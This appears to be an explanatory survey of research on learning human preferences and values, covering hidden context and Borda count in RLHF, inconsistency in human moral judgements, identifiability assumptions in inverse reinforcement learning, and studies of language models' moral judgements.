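Suppose every judge sees both options in full and never errs, but the judges want different things. For 60 percent of them, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. For the other 40 percent, A is worth 0 and B is worth 3. If a randomly chosen judge makes each comparison, A wins 60 percent of the time. But if different people's values share a scale, A is worth 0.6 on average and B is worth 1.2.

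If B were worth only 1 to the people who prefer it, its average would be 0.4 and A would be better. The votes would be the same, so no number of votes can show which option has the higher average.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the learner's data, including the judge's identity, the instructions the judge was following, and passing influences such as the day of the week. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

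Judges' random mistakes give some information about how strongly they feel, but not enough to determine which option is better on average. If everyone in the 60/40 population errs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins only 46 percent of comparisons, because those who prefer B rarely choose A by mistake. But A also wins 46 percent of the time if 40 percent of people value A 5 above B and the rest value B 2.2 above A, and in that population A is better on average, by about 0.7. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't determine the ranking by average value, whatever continuous curve relates value differences to choices.

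Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the usual method instead ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats a random alternative. The rule gives little weight to how much people care. It also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by voting against a strong rival of their favourite even when they like the other option less.

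Shirali and colleagues show how Borda count can favour an option nobody likes much. In their example, one third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third reverse the values for long and short, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and medium ones only 1, but Borda count ranks the medium summary first because it beats each of the others in 50.3 percent of comparisons.

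The result can also depend on which options the engineers include. Suppose one group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5, and the third has the lowest, 4. Borda count ranks the second answer highest if the third makes up 2 percent of the sampled alternatives, but ranks the first answer highest if the third makes up 4 percent. Shirali and colleagues estimated values for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of these questions and the top choice for 136.

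### How much is lost, and which data would help

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the usual method learns the ranking by average value if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. This condition is plausible when the departures are moods or slips. It fails in the 60/40 population, where the people who undervalue A relative to the average also overvalue B, and by a larger amount.

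Another reply is that the loss may be tolerable. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula with reliability β. They ask how many times better the best option's average value can be than that of the learner's choice. If each person makes only one comparison, every method faces some population in which this factor is at least

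(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited data. At β = 1, when people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 about 73 percent of the time, the factor is 1.08. At β = 5, when they do so 99 percent of the time, it is 2.5. More reliable judges make the problem worse because the logistic curve flattens at the ends, so someone who cares a great deal adds little more to the vote than someone who cares moderately.

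*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* matches this lower limit. It looks for a randomised policy that does as well as possible in comparisons against any rival. Gölz and colleagues find that its factor stays at about β/2 even when the system has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. The factor for standard RLHF can reach about β without that constraint and can grow exponentially in β with it. These results are good support for learning from comparisons, but weaker support for RLHF, the method engineers usually use.

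More anonymous votes don't remove the loss, but recording which answers came from the same person can reduce it. In the original 60/40 population with Bradley–Terry errors, suppose each person answers the same question twice and errs independently each time. Then 32 percent choose A both times. In the alternative population, where A is better on average, 40 percent do. If everyone had the same values, 21 percent would. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of answers to estimate how much people differ and to correct the learned policy approximately.

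If the data include an answer from every type of person, the learner can exactly recover the policy with the highest average value. When two people with Bradley–Terry errors answer independently and agree, the odds that both chose A over B depend on the sum of their value differences, which is what the learner needs to find the average. Shirali and colleagues tested this by simulating three types of people with different tastes in length. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the average value in 89.6 percent of test cases, and one trained only on unanimous labels matched it in 93.9 percent. Training only on unanimous labels discards every case on which people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods which train a policy directly from the labels, without reward models for the separate types, can't avoid this when there are more than three types.

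None of this helps if judges never err. Linked answers would then show which judges prefer B, but not whether B is worth 1 or 3 to them, so the learner would have to ask about gambles.

### Testing for hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context from comparisons alone. Their model gives each answer a distribution of possible values instead of a single value. They then calculate

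r² = (variance of the mean values)/(variance of the mean values + average variance within answers).

A low r² suggests that much of the variation comes from something the learner can't see.

They tried this on a public dataset in which judges chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. With a bell-shaped distribution for each answer, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With a second version of the model, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The test therefore detected the mixture, although it had no information about the two instructions. But r² was 0.53 both for the combined data in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second, so a single r² means little without something to compare it with.

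A learner can also use the spread to be cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated distribution reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. This scoring makes the system avoid answers on which the two instructions conflict, but it doesn't determine how much weight each instruction should have.

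A split vote may not come from lasting differences between people. If 20 percent prefer A and the other 80 percent don't care and pick at random, A wins 60 percent of the time, just as it would if 60 percent preferred A and 40 percent preferred B. A "no preference" button would separate these two populations, provided that people were willing to press it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how far comparisons can separate stable differences between people from answers that a forced choice hides. For groups whose preferences do differ, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument for collecting richer feedback than choices between two answers, such as rankings of three.

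### Answers without a settled preference

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF data contain many such answers, and that engineers should check for them before deciding how to combine people's preferences. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated.

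Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A *non-attitude* is an answer with no preference behind it. A *constructed preference* is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it can change with the wording. A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task, such as a misunderstanding or careless reading. Only the remaining responses express genuine preferences, which may still be weak.

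Some people gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to the same or similar material. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in the PRISM dataset and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100, and a differently worded request for much the same help as 0.

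The PluriHarms total overstates the problem, because more than half of those pairs contained prompts that did differ in how harmful they were. Even among the 281 pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM and found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine preference. That classification relies on their reading of the material, since what the raters had in mind can't be determined from the scores.

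Their most important finding for training is that consistent and inconsistent raters judged harm differently. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. A rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the link between consistency and higher scores may come partly from people who use only the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

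### How often people reverse a moral judgement

Better evidence about moral judgements comes from experiments that repeat the same case. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how many dependants they had. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with eight features. Both teams hid the repeated cases among dozens of others and shuffled the order of patients and features, so participants could not easily recall their earlier answers.

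| Study | Participants | Repeated cases | Answers that went against the person's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study, up to 10 sessions | 82 | uncontroversial | 1% or less |
| Boerstler and colleagues, both studies, up to 10 sessions | 30 and 82 | controversial | 10–18% |
| Keswani and colleagues, 3 to 5 sessions | 404 | from few to many trade-offs | 6–20% |

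Participants in the larger study saw each repeated case between six and ten times. Someone who tossed a coin every time would go against their own more frequent choice in only 34 to 38 percent of answers, because a short run of tosses often favours one side by luck. A rate of 20 percent is therefore more than half of what pure chance would produce, while 6 percent is far below it.

Unstable answers also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group usually got worse as more questions passed after training.

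Ghafouri and colleagues think the best reply is that richer models of error can account for these inconsistencies, for instance by estimating each judge's reliability and each question's difficulty. Liu and colleagues likewise treat noisy and differing feedback as a problem for statistical models with unobserved variables. The kidney results fit this view quite well, because people reversed themselves more often on cases that their other choices implied were close, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Under that model, someone who picks the same patient 86 percent of the time would value that choice at 1.8 more than the alternative. More data of the same kind does help here, because more repetitions would measure this difference better.

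Repeating a question doesn't help when a judge's answers are inconsistent because of the wording. If a judge prefers a treatment described as having a 90 percent survival rate to the same treatment described as having a 10 percent death rate, repeating both questions only gives a more precise estimate of the effect of the wording. The learner needs judgements of the same case in several wordings, and has to assume that the wording shouldn't matter.

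A learner also cannot tell from repeated choices which changes of mind to follow. Some participants in the larger kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have become tired, in which case a learner should prefer their earlier answers, or may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should prefer the later ones. In an interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents mattered after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Spizzirri (2026) notes more generally in *The Specification Trap* that a choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that the recorded choice is the same in each case.

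A person's choices may be unstable for at least two reasons, and we can't tell which applies from the choices alone. If the person wavers because two patients have almost equal claims by that person's own values, choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. A defender of current practice could therefore argue that little is at stake in the unstable cases. But people may also waver because strong considerations on each side have no common scale. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, argues that many conflicts between values are like this. If so, a reward model would record a near tie where the person faces a serious loss either way.

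## Assumptions that make recovery possible

People waver most over close calls, so their answers to them are noisy. But a learner can infer more from a close call than from a clear case if it assumes something about how the person decides. Researchers have developed several assumptions that narrow down a person's possible values, and each leads to a different kind of error if it is false.

### Decisions made before the facts are known

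A doctor in an emergency room has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack without knowing whether the patient is having one. Let a be the harm of treating someone who doesn't need it and b the harm of failing to treat someone who does, each compared with the right decision for that patient. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected harm of (1 − q)a and not treating has an expected harm of qb. Treating is therefore the better choice when

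q ≥ c, where c = a/(a + b).

A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment will treat a patient when the chance of a heart attack is above a threshold of c = 1/20, or 5 percent. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies how well an observer can infer c from a list of patients and decisions, a problem called *inverse decision theory*.

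If it is certain whether each patient is having a heart attack, all doctors treat those who are and send the rest home. Every treatment threshold c between 0 and 1 fits these decisions, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then estimate c reliably, however many decisions it observes. Nearly certain cases add little. Treating a patient with a 90 percent probability of a heart attack shows only that c is at most 0.9, so a missed heart attack is at least one ninth as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which was already clear. But if the doctor treats a patient at 6 percent and sends home one at 4 percent, c lies between those numbers, and a missed heart attack is between about 16 and 24 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Each borderline decision is a choice between gambles, so it reveals the relative size of the two harms even if the doctor never errs.

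Suppose the observer wants an estimate within ε of c, with a probability of failure of at most δ. Let p_c measure how common borderline patients are, so that at least a share p_c·ε of patients have a probability within ε above c, and at least the same share have one within ε below it. Then

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(p_c·ε)

decisions are enough. The estimate can miss by more than ε only if the sample contains no patient from one of the two bands. For each band, the chance of this is at most (1 − p_c·ε)^m, which is below e^(−p_c·ε·m), and adding the chances for the two bands gives the bound. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

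For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the observer needs 185 decisions if 2 percent of patients fall in each band, and 3,689 if only one in 1,000 does. Predicting the doctor's decisions is easier than finding c. If only 1 percent of patients have a probability between 5 and 20 percent, an observer who puts the threshold at 20 percent will predict 99 percent of decisions correctly, but will wrongly believe that the doctor considers a missed heart attack only four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

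### A doctor who ignores part of the record

Uncertain cases also let the observer drop the assumption that the doctor decides optimally. Suppose the doctor has a threshold of 5 percent but looks only at blood pressure and heart rate.

| Patient | Probability from the full record | Probability from the two measurements | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4% | send home |
| B | 2% | 8% | treat |

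An observer who assumes the doctor uses the full record reaches a contradiction, because patient A's case implies that c is above 0.30 and patient B's case implies that it is at most 0.02. An observer who knows which measurements the doctor uses concludes that c is between 0.04 and 0.08. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the same formula for m applies in this case, except that p_c now counts patients who are borderline on the information the doctor uses.

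If the observer doesn't know what the doctor looks at, it can search for a set of measurements and a threshold that reproduce every decision. The number of decisions it needs then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The guarantee also needs a technical condition on how closely decisions based on one set of measurements can match decisions based on another. If the doctor relies on only a few measurements, the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements in the record.

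Clear cases do not help in this way. A doctor who gets them wrong must do so either at random or always, and neither is plausible in an emergency room. Even in uncertain cases, unlimited decisions do not determine c if the observer assumes only that the doctor's average harm is close to the lowest possible.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected harm, and they acknowledge that people may not do this. Suppose a doctor has a treatment threshold of 10 percent but overestimates risks near it by a factor of two. The doctor will treat patients whose true risk is at least 5 percent. The observer will then infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when the doctor considers it nine times as bad, and the wrong figure will fit every decision. The same problem affects Laidlaw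 and Russell's proposal to test fairness by estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance. A difference could mean that the doctor cares less about one group or misjudges that group's risks.

### Fixing the reward of one action

In sequential tasks, a maximum-causal-entropy person's behaviour leaves one free number f(s) for every state. The economists' assumption of a known reward for one reference action, called *normalisation*, removes this freedom. If a₀ is the reference action and g(s) its assumed reward, f must satisfy

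f(s) = g(s) − λ ln π(a₀|s) + γE[f(s′)],

where the average is over the states that a₀ can lead to. This gives one equation for each unknown, and with a discount rate below 1 there is exactly one solution. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) lists other versions, such as assuming that the rewards in each state add up to zero.

Suppose a person who is ill can either wait, and stay ill for another day, or take a treatment that cures them for good. On any day of illness, they take the treatment with a probability of one half. Being well earns 0 and requires no decisions. With a discount rate of 0.9 and a weight of 1 on unpredictability, the equations give

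reward for treatment = 6.24 + 10 × (reward for waiting).

The behaviour can't tell us more than this, so the learner has to add an assumption.

| Added assumption | Reward for waiting | Reward for treatment | Best choice if the treatment stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting earns nothing | 0 | 6.24 | treat every day |
| Waiting costs 1 | −1 | −3.76 | never treat |
| A day of illness costs the same with or without treatment | −0.69 | −0.69 | no difference |

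While the treatment works, treating at once is better than waiting forever by 6.24 under all three sets of rewards. If the illness becomes resistant, the answer is different under each set. Under the first assumption, someone who takes an unpleasant treatment to escape pain appears to enjoy the treatment.

If the surroundings hardly change, the learner doesn't need the exact rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of drivers' route preferences that engineers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists usually want the exact rewards, because they use inferred preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. In another example from the paper, economists estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars.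 They calculated that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

The economists' model and the maximum-causal-entropy model predict the same choices but explain the randomness differently. Economists assume that the person has reasons that the observer can't see and that change from day to day. When two options are equally good on average, being able to choose is then worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than being assigned one of them. If the variation is just error, being able to choose is worth nothing extra. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) adds that when the observer's description of the situation is incomplete, the learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. For example, a commuter who never takes the train because they can't climb the station stairs would seem to dislike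 trains.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports simulations in which the reference action's true reward was 0. The older method, DeepPQR, learns the long-run value of actions only from moments when the person takes the reference action. With 40 possible actions, these moments were rare, and DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4. The new method, GenPQR, learns from all actions and kept its error below 0.5.

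In another simulation, with 20 actions, the researchers replaced the assumed reward with a measured one. They estimated the average reward in each state from a second set of records, which showed states and rewards but not actions. With 5,000 of these records, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the new method with the assumed reward. With only 100, the two were about equally accurate. Measuring is clearly better where it is possible, but outside a simulation someone still has to assume that the recorded outcome, such as a patient's blood pressure, is what the person cares about.

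With some reward function, the maximum-causal-entropy model behind these methods can fit any behaviour in which the person takes each action at least some of the time. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the person plans as the model assumes, and the method returns a single, precise answer even for someone who doesn't plan that way at all.

### A few features that matter

A learner can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The third row of the treatment table uses a single feature, a day of illness, and the behaviour then determines its weight. With two features, one for waiting and one for treatment, the behaviour no longer determines the weights, because adding 1 to the first weight and 10 to the second changes nothing the person does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test for this, based on the curvature of the quality of fit as a function of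 the weights. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when the curvature is zero in the direction from one set to the other.

With many features, the learner may also assume *sparsity*, meaning that only a few weights are nonzero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) analyses this assumption for pairwise comparisons whose error curve the learner knows. Without sparsity, the squared error in the estimated value differences falls as d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. If only k weights are nonzero, the best possible rate is (k/n) ln(d/k). With 2,048 features and 20 nonzero weights, k ln(d/k) is about 93, so the learner needs about 1/22 as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

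Reaching this rate by trying every set of 20 features would mean fitting about 6 × 10⁴⁷ models. Yao and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero and keeps the computation easy. The squared error then falls as (k/n) ln d, as long as the features in the comparisons aren't too strongly correlated. Without that condition, they prove only the square root of this rate, so halving the squared error takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many. The penalty works for weighted sums because each relevant feature shifts the judge's choices by itself, but it doesn't help with a parity rule on a few features, even though that rule is also sparse.

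Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on public datasets of comparisons between answers. When they trained only the last layer of a language model, with 2,048 features, the penalty improved accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3 percent. When they trained whole models, the gain was 0.9 percent. These modest but useful gains in prediction don't show that the selected features are the ones people care about, since nobody knows the true weights. On one dataset, the model used about 4.5 percent of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5 percent after 3,200, so at least part of the apparent simplicity came from a shortage of data.

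Sparsity, like the length of a rule, depends on the vocabulary. A false assumption of sparsity causes the most harmful errors on features that are important but rare in the comparisons. If the data contain little information about such a feature, the penalty sets its weight to zero, and a system that optimises the inferred function will treat the feature as worthless.

### Values that change over time

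People's goals can change while an observer watches, which makes the ambiguity worse because each time step can have its own reward function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study two assumptions that reduce this ambiguity.

One assumption that makes recovery possible is that rewards rarely change. An algorithm can then start at the last step and work backwards, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward function can explain the behaviour in it. When none can, it starts a new interval. This provably finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

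The other assumption is that the reward at every step combines the same few features, which the learner doesn't know in advance. A table with one column of rewards for each step then has *low rank*, meaning that a few columns are enough to build all the others. Finding the table of lowest rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, a related quantity that standard methods can handle.

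They tested both on a simulated walker in a grid of 25 squares, over 50 steps. In the first test, the walker's rewards changed five times.

| Recorded walks | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With eight million walks, the algorithm also found all the right times, but no person could supply that many. With fewer walks, it found a simpler history than the true one, much as Yao and colleagues' penalty selected fewer features when comparisons were scarce.

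In the second test, the walker wanted to be at home or at a source of water, in proportions that drifted over time. The method recovered both features, but only after the researchers aligned its output with the true ones. "Home" and "water" fit the behaviour as well as "home plus water" and "home minus water" do, so the assumption fixes the set of possible combinations but not which features are the person's own. Planning depends on the combined reward. When Shehab and colleagues added walls to the grid, the policy from their learned rewards scored −1.252 on a measure of how well it predicted the walker's new behaviour. The true rewards scored −1.250, and two earlier methods scored −1.324 and −1.355.

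### Acting well without the true reward

A learner doesn't always need to settle on one reward function. In the treatment example, continuing a treatment that has stopped working is worse than waiting whenever the penalty for a day of waiting is more than 0.69. A learner that knows only that the penalty is between 0.7 and 5 can stop treating without knowing the exact value.

The worst-case method of Lazzati and Metelli can also combine demonstrations and comparisons, by keeping only the reward functions that fit all of them. They define the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for a task as the smallest worst-case error the learner can guarantee. They give an efficient algorithm for one task, estimating how much more a person values one policy than another. The best estimate is the midpoint between the lowest and highest differences in value that fit the evidence, and the uninformativeness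 is half the distance between them.

In one simulation, Alice drives along a road and likes passing a ball, a square and a triangle to different degrees. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The algorithm returns an estimate of 0.2 and guarantees an error of at most 0.82, which is too large to determine for certain which policy she prefers. A method that picked any compatible reward function could be wrong by as much as 1.64 and would not report this possible error.

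This guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set. Suppose Alice misreads one comparison, and the remaining values run from −0.6 to −0.2. The algorithm would return −0.4 with a guaranteed error of at most 0.2, but the real error would be 0.79. Wrong evidence can therefore make the guarantee look stronger. Allowing for errors, for instance by assuming that a demonstration is within some margin of optimal, helps protect against this, but it enlarges the set and weakens the guarantee.

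The averaging method of Lazzati and Metelli treats all policies as equally likely in advance and plans with an average called the *reward centroid*. For an optimal person, the rescaled centroid is 1 for each action the person takes in the states they visit and 0 for every other action in those states. For a maximum-causal-entropy person, it is the logarithm of how often they take the action.

The centroid is easy to estimate. Suppose an optimal person visits 100 states, and each appears in at least 10 percent of demonstrations. If the demonstrations are long enough, 76 of them are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 percent confidence. Planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward function, if the learner is right about how the person plans.

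In a new environment, optimising the centroid mostly reproduces what the person did, because the centroid contains no information about which consequences the person wanted. For an optimal person, it is the same reward that Armstrong and Mindermann paired with their greedy planner to explain any behaviour without referring to real goals. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a grid in which the arrow actions moved the learner in the opposite direction from before, and the resulting policies still tended to repeat the person's actions. In the treatment example, the centroid gives both actions −0.69 (third row of the table), so it doesn't favour either once the treatment stops working.

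### If the assumption is false

The approaches differ in what they still guarantee when their assumption fails, and in whether the learner could notice.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Would the data show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor acts above a threshold on known probabilities | c converges to a wrong number | only if no single threshold fits |
| The reference action has a known reward | policy rankings stay right in the same environment, but plans for new ones may fail | no |
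| Few features matter | the learner gets the best-fitting simple rule | often, through poor predictions, but not for features missing from the data |
| Rewards rarely change, or share a few features | the learner gets the simplest history that fits | only if the simplest history is complicated |
| The true reward is in the compatible set | the worst-case bound no longer holds | only if no reward fits all the evidence |
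| All policies are equally likely in advance | the average may suit this person badly in new environments | no |

The rows for the reference action and the centroid depend on the assumption that the person plans the way the learner expects. If that assumption is also wrong, even the rankings in the original environment may be wrong.

A learner can check whether the assumed reference reward matters by planning with several plausible values for it. In the treatment example, every value leads to the same advice while the treatment works, so an error in the assumed value does no harm. When the treatment stops working, the advice changes as the assumed penalty for a day of illness passes 0.69, so someone has to find out how bad the illness is.

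## What prior knowledge of human values contributes

People know that illness is usually bad without studying a sick person's choices. A learner that already knows this can reject a reward function in which a day of illness is no worse than a healthy one, even if it fits the person's behaviour. Such knowledge takes the form of a *prior*, the weight a learner gives each candidate reward function before it sees any judgements.

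Suppose the true rule starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each label halves the total weight of its rivals. After m labels, the odds in favour of the true rule are 2^m to 999. A probability of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so 2^m must be at least 19 × 999 = 18,981, which takes 15 labels. If the true rule starts at 1 in 10, 2^m must be at least 19 × 9 = 171, which takes 8 labels.

| Labels | Probability of the true rule, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 10 |
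|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 64% |
| 8 | 20% | 97% |
| 12 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 15 | 97% | 99.97% |

A prior that is 100 times better saves only seven labels here, because each label is so informative. The saving grows when labels are less informative. If the judge errs 10 percent of the time, which roughly halves the information in a label, the learner typically needs about 27 labels with the weaker prior and 14 with the better one. If the judge never errs but the rival rules disagree with the true rule on only one case in 100, the learner typically needs about 981 labels with the weaker prior and 512 with the better one.

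Some rival rules agree with the true rule on every case the judge sees. For example, if no judged case has feature 12, the labels can't distinguish the true parity rule from the same rule without that feature. If the learner's prior odds that feature 12 matters are 10 to 1, they will still be 10 to 1 after a million labels. The learner's conclusion about feature 12 therefore depends entirely on the prior, and more labels of this kind won't correct the prior if it is wrong.

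### What language models know about verdicts

Human writing is full of praise, blame and excuses, so a language model can predict many verdicts before any judge has labelled a case for it. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the extent of this ability. The researchers took an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. Most of the judgements came from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Many entries are template-generated negations or rewordings of others, so the collection contains fewer separate human verdicts than its size suggests.

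The resulting system, Delphi, matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 percent of held-out cases. GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without examples. GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent without examples and 82.8 percent with some in its prompt, so part of the gap may come from a lack of examples showing how this dataset's cases are labelled. When the researchers trained Delphi on only 0.1 percent of the data, about 1,700 judgements, it reached 86.9 percent, about six points below its score with the full dataset.

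Delphi could also handle some reversals. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. In 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test such changes, adding context to a simple case always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and by the same amount 74.5 percent of the time.

Delphi made mistakes on unusual cases, and its answers sometimes changed with wording that shouldn't have mattered. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of query that Delphi got wrong but people rarely would. They also tested 8,094 statements that a group of people has some human right. Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them, but only 0.2 percent when the statements said that the group *should* have the right.

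Outside researchers found similar problems in the public version. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that Delphi almost always agreed with "Sometimes I am proud of my country", apparently because it treated "sometimes" as part of "always". People usually take the sentence to mean "sometimes but not always". In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children okay and objected only at $15 billion.

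Jiang and colleagues tried to correct such errors by combining Delphi with ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill". Accuracy fell by 2 percent on ordinary cases but rose by 3.7 percent on difficult queries from the public website, so written principles can supply some of what the examples leave out.

High accuracy on held-out cases also depends on which cases are in the collection. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first Delphi paper, objects that nobody knows what would make a sample of moral situations representative. Some of Delphi's verdicts weren't moral judgements. For example, its verdict that drinking soy milk is bad for someone allergic to soy is medical advice.

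### Agreement on new cases

Later studies have tested general-purpose models on cases designed to separate knowledge of values from familiarity with common phrases. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 actions from earlier experiments and altered a few words in each to change its meaning. They asked 374 people and four models to rate the actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

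| Action and its altered version | People's average ratings | GPT-4o-mini's average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

The correlation between people's ratings and the models' was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original actions, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones. The alterations moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. Tested on the original actions alone, the models would have appeared to have learned people's values almost perfectly. But all four models were old or small even in 2025, so the result is better evidence of how such tests can mislead than of what current models can do.

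Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. They then changed the context, for example by replacing anonymous hostages with the decision-maker's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. People also became more willing, but they responded most strongly to family ties, whereas most models responded most strongly to an explicit statement of the benefits.

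A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether it would change its answers in the same cases as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human verdict (break the rule, keep it or unclear) in half the dilemmas, and the correlation between its shifts and people's ranged from 0.09 to 0.40, depending on the kind of change. An older open model agreed on 35 percent of dilemmas, but its correlations were as high as 0.61. The human survey covered only 20 dilemmas, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.4 from zero with much confidence.

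A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), people and five models judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across these four cases, the models' average character ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of one of the two human samples. A high correlation is easy to reach with only four averages, and one model reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost equally.

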